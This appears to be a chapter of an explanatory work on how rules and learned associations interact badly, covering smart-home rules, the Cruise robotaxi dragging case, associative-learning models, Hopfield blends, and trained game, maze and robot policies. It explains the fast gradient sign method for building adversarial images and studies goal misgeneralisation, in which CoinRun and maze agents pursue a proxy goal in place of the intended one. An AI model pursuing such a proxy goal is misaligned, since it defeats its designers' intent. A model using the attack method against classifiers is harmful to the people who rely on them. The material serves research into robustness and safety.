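### Rules that meet in the physical world

The pricing programs influenced each other through a web page, where Eisen could see every step. Devices in a house can influence each other through the air. Kästner and colleagues imagine a home with separate controllers for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows, where warm air from the heater passes through the fan and out of an open window. If one rule turns on the heater when the room is below 20 degrees and another opens the window when it is above 23, the temperature can swing back and forth for hours on a cold day, triggering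 each rule in turn, if the heater is slow to cool down. Neither rule mentions the other's device, so an analyst who compared only the text of the rules would not see that they interact.

To predict every such effect, the designer would need to know the layout of the house and how air moves through it. Kästner and colleagues consider a model that complete unrealistic. They quote the requirements engineer Michael Jackson: "the physical world has no compositionality." This means that knowing what each device does alone is not enough to predict what the devices will do together.

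Qi Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how common the problem is among rules that people actually use. Their 2019 system, iRuler, searches for harmful interactions between rules on IFTTT, a service whose users connect devices and websites with instructions of the form "if this, then that". The researchers used the installation counts of 315,393 rules to simulate plausible households, and iRuler found a potential harmful interaction in 66 per cent of the households. This suggests that ordinary collections of rules could often interact harmfully, but it doesn't measure how often they do, since a potential interaction may never occur in practice.

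### When the inputs come from a trained network

Written rules now often act on the output of trained networks, which makes it harder to say what went wrong. Kästner and colleagues discuss a program that captions photographs in three stages. One network lists the objects, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences from that list, and a third component picks the best match. For one photograph, the program produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first stage had wrongly detected a blender, though with low confidence, the second had written an odd sentence, and the third had chosen it.

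Correcting one stage can make the result worse. Another photograph showed a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the program's caption put the bear on top of a computer. When researchers replaced the first stage's output with a perfect list of objects, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although there was no person in the photograph. Kästner and colleagues suggest that "glasses" now had more influence on the caption, and that the language model scored glasses as more plausible on a person than on a bear.

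### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed in front of the taxi and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

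Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise provided the data that Exponent used, and the published version has many redactions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from these documents and advised readers to assume that the documents showed Cruise in the most favourable light.

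The taxi predicted where other road users would go and planned its path accordingly, so it was not a purely reactive system, but its response to a collision was closer to a set of rules. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose a response according to who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. According to Exponent, the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had classified this collision as "frontal". The software classified it as "side", which led to a milder response called an outermost lane stop.

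That verdict came from a failure of perception. Just before the impact, the body of the car hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software was no longer tracking her consistently, and its last estimate placed her beside the car. It had also stopped reliably classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this didn't affect what happened next, because the collision rules treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

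A second error followed. The taxi had stopped in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, and the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

| Part of the sequence | Kind of fault |
|---|---|
| The software loses track of the pedestrian and places her beside the car | Perception |
| It classes the impact as a side impact | Inference from faulty perception |
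| A side impact calls for pulling over | Written response |
| The car's position doesn't count as the outermost lane | Stored map data |
| The car moves without waiting for a person to check | Written response |

Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scrape along the side of a car, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. Koopman notes that Cruise had also faced heavy criticism for taxis that stopped and blocked streets. In this case, pulling over was disastrous because a person was under the car. The failure was only partly one of interaction between rules, because the software was acting on false information. If it had identified the impact correctly, it would have selected the emergency stop. But the rules allowed one doubtful estimate to set the car moving.

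Koopman argues that the car had enough information to stay still even without classifying the collision correctly. It had recently been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, had lost her, and had then hit something it presumed might be a person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says the car in essence forgot that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian. Koopman thinks the rules should have required approval from Cruise's remote staff before any further movement. Those staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

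An earlier lapse resembles an interaction failure more closely. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path separately with the taxi's own and found no conflict. Exponent reports that it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide.

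It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she had just landed in its lane. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that a slower car would have had more time. He says the taxi had been speeding up the whole time she was crossing its lane, because its trained system predicted that she would be clear before the taxi arrived.

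A rule unrelated to pedestrians finally stopped the dragging. Her body was making one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and a monitor for mechanical problems detected the mismatch and stopped the car. Without that monitor, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update. It reported that the taxi would have remained stationary with the updated software. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that by then Cruise had gone out of business as an operator and none of its driverless software was in use on public roads.

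Before the recall, Cruise searched its driving records and ran extensive simulations, and estimated that the same fault might cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles at the time of the accident.

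## Associations that add up or blend

A weighted sum combines every input into one total, so no input takes precedence over the others. When written rules conflict, by contrast, the system usually follows one of them, and an engineer can find out which.

Suppose a burglar alarm adds up scores from its sensors and sounds when the total reaches 1. A rattling window scores 0.6, and so does movement in the hall. Neither sets off the alarm alone, but together they do. This is sensible when a burglar causes both. But on a windy night the window may rattle just as the cat crosses the hall, and the alarm will sound because it adds the two scores whether or not the events are related.

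### What a sum cannot do

A weighted sum cannot represent every policy. Suppose a dispensing program should offer a drug for symptom A or symptom B alone, but withhold it when a patient has both, because together they point to a different illness. Let the weights of the two symptoms be *a* and *b*. With neither symptom, the total is 0 and the program must do nothing, so the threshold *t* must be positive.

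1. The program responds to A alone, so *a* ≥ *t*.
2. It responds to B alone, so *b* ≥ *t*.
3. Therefore *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so it also responds to both.

No choice of weights avoids this. The designer has to add something that detects the pair.

Adding up associations can produce a simple veto. If dry soil counts toward opening a sprinkler's valve and frost counts against it, frost can keep the valve shut. But other inputs can outweigh the veto. Suppose dry soil adds 1, frost subtracts 0.8, newly sown seed adds 0.4, and the valve opens at 0.5. With dry soil and frost, the total is 0.2 and the valve stays shut. Newly sown seed raises the total to 0.6, so the valve opens despite the frost.

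| Inputs present | Total | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 1.0 | Open |
| Frost | −0.8 | Closed |
| New seed | 0.4 | Closed |
| Dry soil, frost | 0.2 | Closed |
| Dry soil, new seed | 1.4 | Open |
| Frost, new seed | −0.4 | Closed |
| Dry soil, frost, new seed | 0.6 | Open, and the path ices over |

The system responds correctly to every single input and every pair, so a designer who tested all of them would find no fault. It fails only when three inputs combine. To prevent this, frost would have to subtract more than 0.9 from the total, and the designer would have to raise that figure with each new reason to water. It is safer to take frost out of the sum and have it shut the valve whatever the total.

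### Learning the weights

Psychologists who study conditioning in animals have worked for decades on how weights form and what happens when cues meet. In a typical experiment, food follows a tone until the animal responds to the tone as a sign of food. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, set out the rule by which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's model changes a cue's strength on each trial:

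ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total)

V is the strength of the cue, and V_total is the summed strength of all the cues present. λ is the greatest strength the reward can support, while α and β set the speed of learning and depend on the cue and the reward. The bracketed term is the animal's error, the difference between what happened and what it predicted from all the cues together.

If λ = 1 and αβ = 0.2, cue A's strength rises from 0 to 0.2 the first time food follows it. The error is then 0.8, so the next trial adds 0.16, and after 20 trials the strength is 0.99. If cue B is trained separately in the same way, and A and B are then presented together for the first time, the model adds their strengths and predicts nearly twice the usual response, an effect psychologists call summation.

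If a single ordinary portion of food follows the pair, the animal has expected too much, and both strengths fall:

| Trial with A and B together | Strength of each cue | Total predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.36 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.22 | −0.22 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

In this effect, called overexpectation, each cue loses half its strength even though food followed it on every trial. Correcting the response to the pair has halved the response to each cue alone. If the animal, or a machine with the same rule, needed a strength of 0.8 to act, it would no longer act on A or B alone.

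The rule also explains blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats. The rats first learned that A signalled a shock, and then received the same shock after A and B together. They learned very little about B, because A already predicted the shock and left almost no error to learn from. A learner of this kind can therefore fail to learn a useful cue because it learned another one first. This matters for trained policies, which may learn a shortcut feature first.

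Machine learning uses the same mathematics. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, equivalence to the model became a benchmark for neural-network theories of learning, and researchers often achieved it with the Widrow–Hoff delta rule, a formula from engineering. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, extends the rule to predictions that change from moment to moment.

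### When a combination is a cue of its own

If food follows A alone and B alone but never the two together, animals learn to respond to each alone but not to the pair, which the dispensing program could not do. This task is called negative patterning. The basic Rescorla–Wagner model always predicts the strongest response to the pair, the opposite of what animals learn.

Wagner and Rescorla repaired the model by supposing that the pair creates an extra cue, X, present only when A and B occur together. If A and B each have a strength of 1 and X has a strength of −2, the total is 1 for either cue alone and 0 for both. Covering every combination this way requires many extra cues, because the number of combinations roughly doubles each time a cue like A or B is added.

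John Pearce proposed a more radical alternative, a configural theory, in which the animal stores each whole pattern as one unit. A new pattern gains strength from stored patterns according to how similar they are. Similarity is the square of the number of shared elements, divided by the product of the numbers of elements in the two patterns. A shares one element with AB, so their similarity is 1²/(1 × 2), or one half. If an animal has learned about A and B separately, each to a strength of 1, the pair gains one half from each when the animal first meets them together. The total is 1, so the theory predicts that the response won't double.

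Edward Redhead and Pearce tested the two theories on pigeons. Food followed cue A alone and cues B and C together, but never all three together. In Pearce's theory, the triple has a similarity of one third to A and two thirds to BC, so the birds should find BC harder than A to tell from the triple. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts the opposite. B and C both gain strength and their strengths add, so the birds should respond more strongly to BC than to A, and the difference from their weak response to the triple should be larger for BC. *Similarity and Discrimination-Learning* (1995) reports that the pigeons found A easier to tell from the triple, as Pearce predicted. In three further experiments, food followed each cue alone and each pair but not the triple, and the pigeons again found the single cues easier to tell from the triple than the pairs.

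An experiment by Rescorla, described in *SSCC TD* (Mondragón, Gray and colleagues, 2014), favored the additive theory instead. Animals received food after AD and after BC, but not after AB, and were then tested with a new pair, CD. On the additive theory, A and B lose their strength in the unrewarded trials while C and D end up with a full unit each, so CD should produce a response of 2, compared with 1 for AD or BC. Pearce's similarity formula predicts only about 0.57 for CD. The animals responded more to CD than to either AD or BC.

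The kind of cue seems to explain some of the conflict. Soto, Vogel and colleagues note in *Generality of the summation effect in human causal learning* that many studies of rats and rabbits have found summation with cues from different senses, such as a light and a tone, while studies of pigeons with visual cues have consistently failed to find it. The failures may depend on where the cues are. In *Summation in autoshaping*, Rescorla and Coldwell (1995) found that pigeons responded no more to two small, localized lights than to one, but compounds that included a diffuse cue did show an effect in a further test. Wagner suggests that animals add cues they perceive as separate and merge cues they perceive as a single object.

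Whether responses appear to add up also depends on how the experimenter measures them. Soto and colleagues asked 48 students to act as allergists and learn which foods made a patient ill. Some students learned only that a food caused a reaction. When they later rated how likely two such foods together were to cause a reaction, their ratings were not reliably higher than for one food. Others learned that each food caused a reaction of 10 points out of 20, and they gave clearly higher ratings to two foods together than to one. A person who is already sure that one food causes a reaction cannot rate a reaction to two as more likely. Similarly, a tester who measures only whether a system responds, and not how strongly, could miss responses that add up.

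Whether a system stores a veto as a weight or as a whole pattern matters when training continues. Pearce and Wilson trained rats with food after A but not after AB. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, A ends with a strength of 1 and B with −1. The experimenters then gave food after B alone. According to the model, this should turn B's −1 into +1, so that adding B would double the response to A instead of vetoing it. Pearce and Bouton report that the rats' response to AB recovered somewhat, but the predicted reversal did not occur. An engineered system that sums weights lacks this protection. If a sprinkler learned its negative weight for frost from examples, later examples that raised the weight for an unrelated reason would remove the veto wherever it applied.

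Animals still find some combinations hard. In an experiment by Justin Harris and colleagues, food followed AB and CD but not AC and BD. Each cue appeared equally often with and without food, so no cue alone was informative. No weighted sum of the cues can solve the problem, because the two rewarded pairs have the same total strength as the two unrewarded pairs, A + B + C + D. Rats solved it, but more slowly than negative patterning. Mondragón and colleagues found that their own model, which adds a cue for each combination as Wagner and Rescorla had proposed, wrongly predicted that this problem would be easier than negative patterning.

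A neural network can build detectors for combinations in its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. A hidden unit with a weight of −2 that switches on only when A and B are both present solves negative patterning exactly as X does. A theorem guarantees that a network with enough hidden units can represent practically any function, but not that training will find the right one. If the training examples never include A and B together, the error doesn't push the network towards a detector for the pair, and the network may simply add their separate effects.

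### Many small shifts in the same direction

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. They first attributed the errors to the nonlinear behaviour of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the small changes could cause the errors simply by adding up.

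A simple classifier might multiply each of the 10,000 pixel values in a 100-by-100 grey image by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by 0.0001. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darken every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, so that every change raises the total. The total then rises by 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1. If each pixel is instead brightened or darkened at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01.

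| Inputs | Aligned shifts | Random shifts (typical size) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The aligned effect grows with the number of inputs, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number. If the classifier changes its answer when the total moves by 0.5, a random shift would need to be 50 times its typical size, so no feasible amount of testing with random noise would find one. An attacker would need to change 5,000 of the 10,000 pixels. This resembles an interaction failure with an order in the thousands, except that any 5,000 pixels would work.

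To find the right direction in a real network, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then shifted every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increased the error. They called this the fast gradient sign method. For a simple linear classifier, the method finds the worst possible shift of a given size. It raised the error rate of one such classifier, which distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s, from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The shifts were a quarter of the full range from white to black, so they were visible, but the digits remained legible. On all ten digits, shifts of the same size made a deeper network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On photographs, a shift as small as the smallest change in brightness that an ordinary image file can record could change the answer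 of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

The results of their attempts at a defence also fitted the arithmetic. Training the digit network on images with random noise hardly helped, and the network still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of the altered images. When they trained a larger network on altered images made to fool it, the rate fell to 17.9 per cent, though the network still assigned very high confidence to its wrong answers.

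Later work has complicated this account. In many deep networks, the output is an exact weighted sum within each region of possible inputs, and the weights change at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) takes the linear explanation to assume that an image and its altered version lie in the same region. In its tests, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the explanation. The result does rule out a single weighted sum that holds all the way from one image to the other, but small effects could still add up across many borders, because neighbouring regions can have similar weights.

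In the same year, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation for what the small shifts exploit. They altered training images slightly so that a network would mistake each one for some other class, then labelled each image with that wrong class. A new network trained only on these images classified unaltered images far better than chance. The faint patterns therefore carried real information about the classes, in a form that people don't notice. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had found that training against single-step attacks gave too little protection against attacks that took many smaller steps.

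Adding up small effects is still the simplest way to show that many individually harmless changes can have a large combined effect, but it no longer fully explains why deep networks are fragile.

### Is there safety in numbers?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about systems with many small influences. In the title's scenario, a machine told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs. Loosemore thought such scenarios assumed a machine that reasons in logical statements and pursues an explicitly written goal. If that goal is badly worded, nothing else in the system restrains the machine.

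In Loosemore's alternative, "swarm relaxation", a very large number of simple elements adjust their states to satisfy weak constraints between them, until the system settles into the state that best satisfies the constraints overall. The system's motives would work the same way as its thinking. A plan to drug everybody would clash with thousands of things the system had learned about consent, harm and what people want, and no single instruction could override them all. Loosemore argued that such systems are flexible and insensitive to noise, and cited the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples.

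Part of this is right. If one of 10,000 equally weighted constraints is badly wrong, it changes the total by a ten-thousandth, whereas an error in a single explicit goal affects everything. Having many constraints also protects against many errors, provided the errors are independent. Suppose each of 10,000 constraints has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a bad plan, and the majority decides. About 3,000 will favour it, with a standard deviation of 46. A majority requires more than 5,000, which is over 43 standard deviations away, so the bad plan will effectively never win.

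The calculation changes if the constraints tend to be wrong together. For *n* constraints whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent constraints would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice between any two constraints, puts a ceiling on the benefit.

| Constraints | Equivalent number if errors are independent | Equivalent number if ρ = 0.01 |
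|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Increasing the number of constraints from 10,000 to a million adds the equivalent of one independent constraint. Rare causes of error that many constraints share are a worse problem. If one situation in a hundred misleads 60 per cent of the constraints at once, the majority is wrong in that situation, and adding more constraints of the same kind will not help.

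In the image classifier with 10,000 small weights, no single weight dominates and random noise has little effect, as Loosemore would predict. The classifier fails when something pushes the inputs in a coordinated way. An attacker can do that deliberately, but constraints learned from the same data may also fail on the same inputs without any attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a single altered image often fools networks with different designs, trained on different portions of the data, and that averaging several models gives little protection. People share errors too, as when nearly everyone sees the same optical illusion.

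Loosemore could fairly reply that swarm relaxation is more than a vote, because the constraints act on one another and a serious clash could make the system reconsider. Loosemore also wanted the system to check its plans with its programmers. But interaction also makes the outcome hard to predict from the parts, because, by Loosemore's description, combinations of elements have properties that depend on what happens inside and between the elements. The system may therefore settle into a state that has the least overall conflict but that nobody designed.

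### Memories that blend

In 1982, John Hopfield described a small, well-understood associative memory network in which associations can add up or blend. Given part of a stored pattern, or a noisy version of it, the network usually settles into the complete pattern, much as a few notes can bring back a tune.

The network has N units, each either +1 or −1, and a pattern is a setting of all of them. To store a set of patterns, the designer multiplies the values of each pair of units in every pattern, adds up the products, and divides by N to get the strength of the connection between the two units. Each connection is a weak constraint on its two units, positive if they usually agree in the stored patterns and negative if they usually disagree.

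To recall a pattern, the network updates its units one at a time. Each unit adds up the values of the others, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and takes the sign of the result. Hopfield showed that an update never raises the network's energy, a measure of how badly its present state violates the constraints overall. The network therefore always settles into a stable state.

The overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern is the share of units that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated pattern. Each stored pattern contributes its value at a unit, multiplied by its overlap with the current state, and the unit's input is the sum of these contributions, apart from a negligible correction. If the network is in stored pattern 1, and the patterns are random and few compared with the number of units, the overlap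 is 1 with pattern 1 and nearly 0 with the rest. Each unit then receives roughly its own value in pattern 1, so it keeps that value and the pattern is stable.

In the next example, each unit takes the majority of its values in three stored patterns. The table shows the four equally common cases in which the majority is +1. The other four are the same with the signs reversed.

| Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Majority | Input to the unit |
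|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The blend agrees with each of the three patterns in three cases out of four, so its overlap with each is 3/4 − 1/4, or one half. The input to each unit is therefore half the sum of the three values, as the last column shows. This input always has the same sign as the majority, so no unit changes. The blend is therefore a resting state, like the stored patterns, even though the designer did not store it.

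A blend of two patterns isn't stable in this way, because the two disagree at about half the units, where their inputs cancel. Blends of three are plentiful, since even ten stored patterns form 120 groups of three. If the network starts from a cue that resembles one pattern much more than the others, it will usually retrieve that pattern, but if the cue resembles three about equally, it may settle into their blend. A designer could therefore test the memory with a noisy version of each pattern and see it work every time without encountering a blend.

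Blends are less stable than stored patterns. In a blend, three quarters of the units receive input only half as strong as they would in a stored pattern, and the blend's energy is higher. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 1985 that a moderate amount of randomness in the updates can move the network out of blends while still letting it hold the stored patterns.

Unstored states can be useful in a program that generates images, where the user may want something new. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also move from a vague starting point towards a stable result. Bao Pham, Dmitry Krotov and colleagues analysed them as associative memories in 2025. Models trained on few images reproduced those images, while models trained on many generated new ones. Near the transition between these two behaviours, the researchers found stable states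 that matched no training image but drew in nearby starting points, like the blends in a Hopfield network. They interpret these states as an early sign of generalisation.

Whether a blend does any harm depends on what happens after retrieval. If a person looks at the result, a strange mixture is a curiosity. It becomes an action only when the retrieved state drives a response directly. Imagine an associative memory that controls a washing tank and stores three procedures, each as a large pattern that includes these settings:

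| Procedure | Inlet | Drain | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | Open | Shut | Off |
| Warm | Shut | Shut | On |
| Hot rinse | Open | Open | On |
| Blend of the three | Open | Shut | On |

Each procedure is safe if the controller moves on in time. The blend keeps pouring water into a heated tank with no open outlet. Each of its settings appears in two safe procedures, so checking the settings one at a time would find nothing unusual. Checking the whole state could catch the blend, because its overlap with each stored procedure would be only about one half. The controller could then refuse to act on any state that is not close to a procedure its designer approved.

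## Learned habits in robots, game players and driverless cars

Nobody chooses the individual links between inputs and actions in a trained policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's connection strengths so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering a robot arm remotely, and training shifts the network's output for each recorded camera image towards the movement the person made. Both methods strengthen the network's response to any cues that accompanied the right action, even if those cues had nothing to do with why it was right.

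### Two cues that never came apart

Suppose a game rewards the player for touching a coin, which always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The policy scores running right by adding two weighted cues, the direction of the coin and the direction of the level's end. Each cue is 1 for right and −1 for left. In training, both cues are always 1 and the correct score is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 produce it.

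| Weight on coin | Weight on level's end | Score in training | Score with the coin behind the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 (turns back for the coin) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 (undecided) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (runs on) |

More training on the same kind of level cannot separate these policies, because none of them makes an error there. The outcome depends on which cue the program learns faster. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, two cues that always appear together and start at zero divide the available strength in proportion to their learning speeds. If the program learns the level's end nine times faster than the coin, the weights settle at 0.9 and 0.1. When the coin is behind the player, the score for running on is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the player runs on, using the level's end as a shortcut feature.

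*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The program playing the game, called the agent, started on the left and had to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

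They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them as if for a different goal. The designers had specified the reward correctly. It is also an interaction failure of order two, because it takes a combination of two conditions to cause it. The agent is right to run on through the middle of a level when no coin is there, and it collects a coin at the end without trouble, but it fails when the coin is in the middle.

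This behaviour could mean that the agent had learned to run right or that it had learned to head for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different shortcut from the part that chooses moves, despite the same training.

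In a maze version, the agent was a mouse, and the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. In another version, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location. The researchers then had the agent choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

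Such habits can form even when the cues don't match perfectly in training. In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could cope with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) let an agent keep learning in the test levels without reward information and reported that it then generalised correctly. The first two remedies depend on the designer knowing which cues to separate. That is easy with one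 coin and one wall, but in a policy with thousands of cues, some pairs will probably appear together throughout training without anyone noticing.

### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of the mouse networks, which had 3.5 million connection strengths. During its training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

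The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. They predicted each choice from three distances: the straight-line distances to the cheese from the corner and from the fork, and the number of steps along the path from the fork to the cheese. Since the mouse usually reached the cheese, guessing "cheese" every time was right in 71.4 per cent of cases. Using the three distances raised this to 82.4 per cent, removing a little over a third of the errors. Straight-line distance from the fork still helped to predict the choice after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. This looks more like a response to cheese that appears close by than like planning, since a system planning a route to the cheese would go by the length of the path.

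About halfway through the network, the image of the maze has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers found by eye that 11 of these channels had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these 11 channels affected behaviour, they replaced the values with ones recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

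The researchers could also steer the mouse by changing just one of 32,768 numbers. Setting one value in a cheese channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. The mouse was hard to steer to some places, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

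Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals that depend on context. In plainer terms, it has at least two learned tendencies, one to move towards cheese and one to move towards the corner, and the layout of the maze determines which is stronger.

### Shard theory

Alexander Turner, one of the researchers in the maze study, had proposed a general theory of this kind with Quintin Pope in 2022. According to shard theory, reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it, in the circumstances where that happened, rather than installing a single goal in the learner. The learner ends up with a collection of "shards", which are influences on its decisions that become active in certain contexts. For example, a child who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard, which becomes active when juice is near and favours actions that led to juice before. Pope and Turner meant the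 theory mainly to explain how people come to have values, and hoped it would also apply to trained AI.

When a situation activates several shards, each pulls behaviour towards the actions it favours. Suppose the corner always exerts a pull of 5 on the mouse, and cheese exerts a pull of 20 divided by its distance in squares. If the cheese is two squares away, its pull is 10 and the mouse goes to the cheese. If it is ten squares away, its pull is only 2 and the mouse goes to the corner. The maze results fit the theory's prediction that behaviour in a mixed context depends on how strongly that context activates each shard, and may not serve the designer's goal or any other single goal.

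Shards need not be reactive. In a simple learner they may directly influence which action it takes, but in a more capable one they influence which plan it chooses, based on its predictions of where each plan would lead. Such a learner looks ahead, though habit still influences which outcomes it favours.

A serious objection is that anyone can cut any policy into fragments like these. If a policy covers 1,000 situations, someone could write a fragment for each one, such as "in situation 1, do what the policy does there". Together the fragments would reproduce the policy perfectly, but they wouldn't help anyone predict what happens in situation 1,001. Even a perfect planner could be cut up this way. The theory is informative only if a few shards cover many situations and someone identifies them before seeing the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

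The maze study partly meets this demand. A handful of channels affected behaviour across many mazes, and editing them had roughly the effect the researchers expected. But the study covered only one small network with two obvious attractions, and predictions based on the three distances were wrong for more than a sixth of the choices. A weighted sum of cues would also explain the results without referring to values.

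### Robots that follow instructions

Robots can learn similar shortcuts. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the next movements of a robot arm. Many of these models do not predict what the movements will do, though some newer ones learn to predict how the scene will change. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Good models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

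Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. When they moved the objects further or changed the task slightly, success often fell to zero. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty space where it had stood. When they typed "fdsgfdsgsd" instead of an instruction, the arm fetched the salad dressing as usual.

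*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of one kind of change at a time. The table shows the success rates of three of the models it tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
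| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

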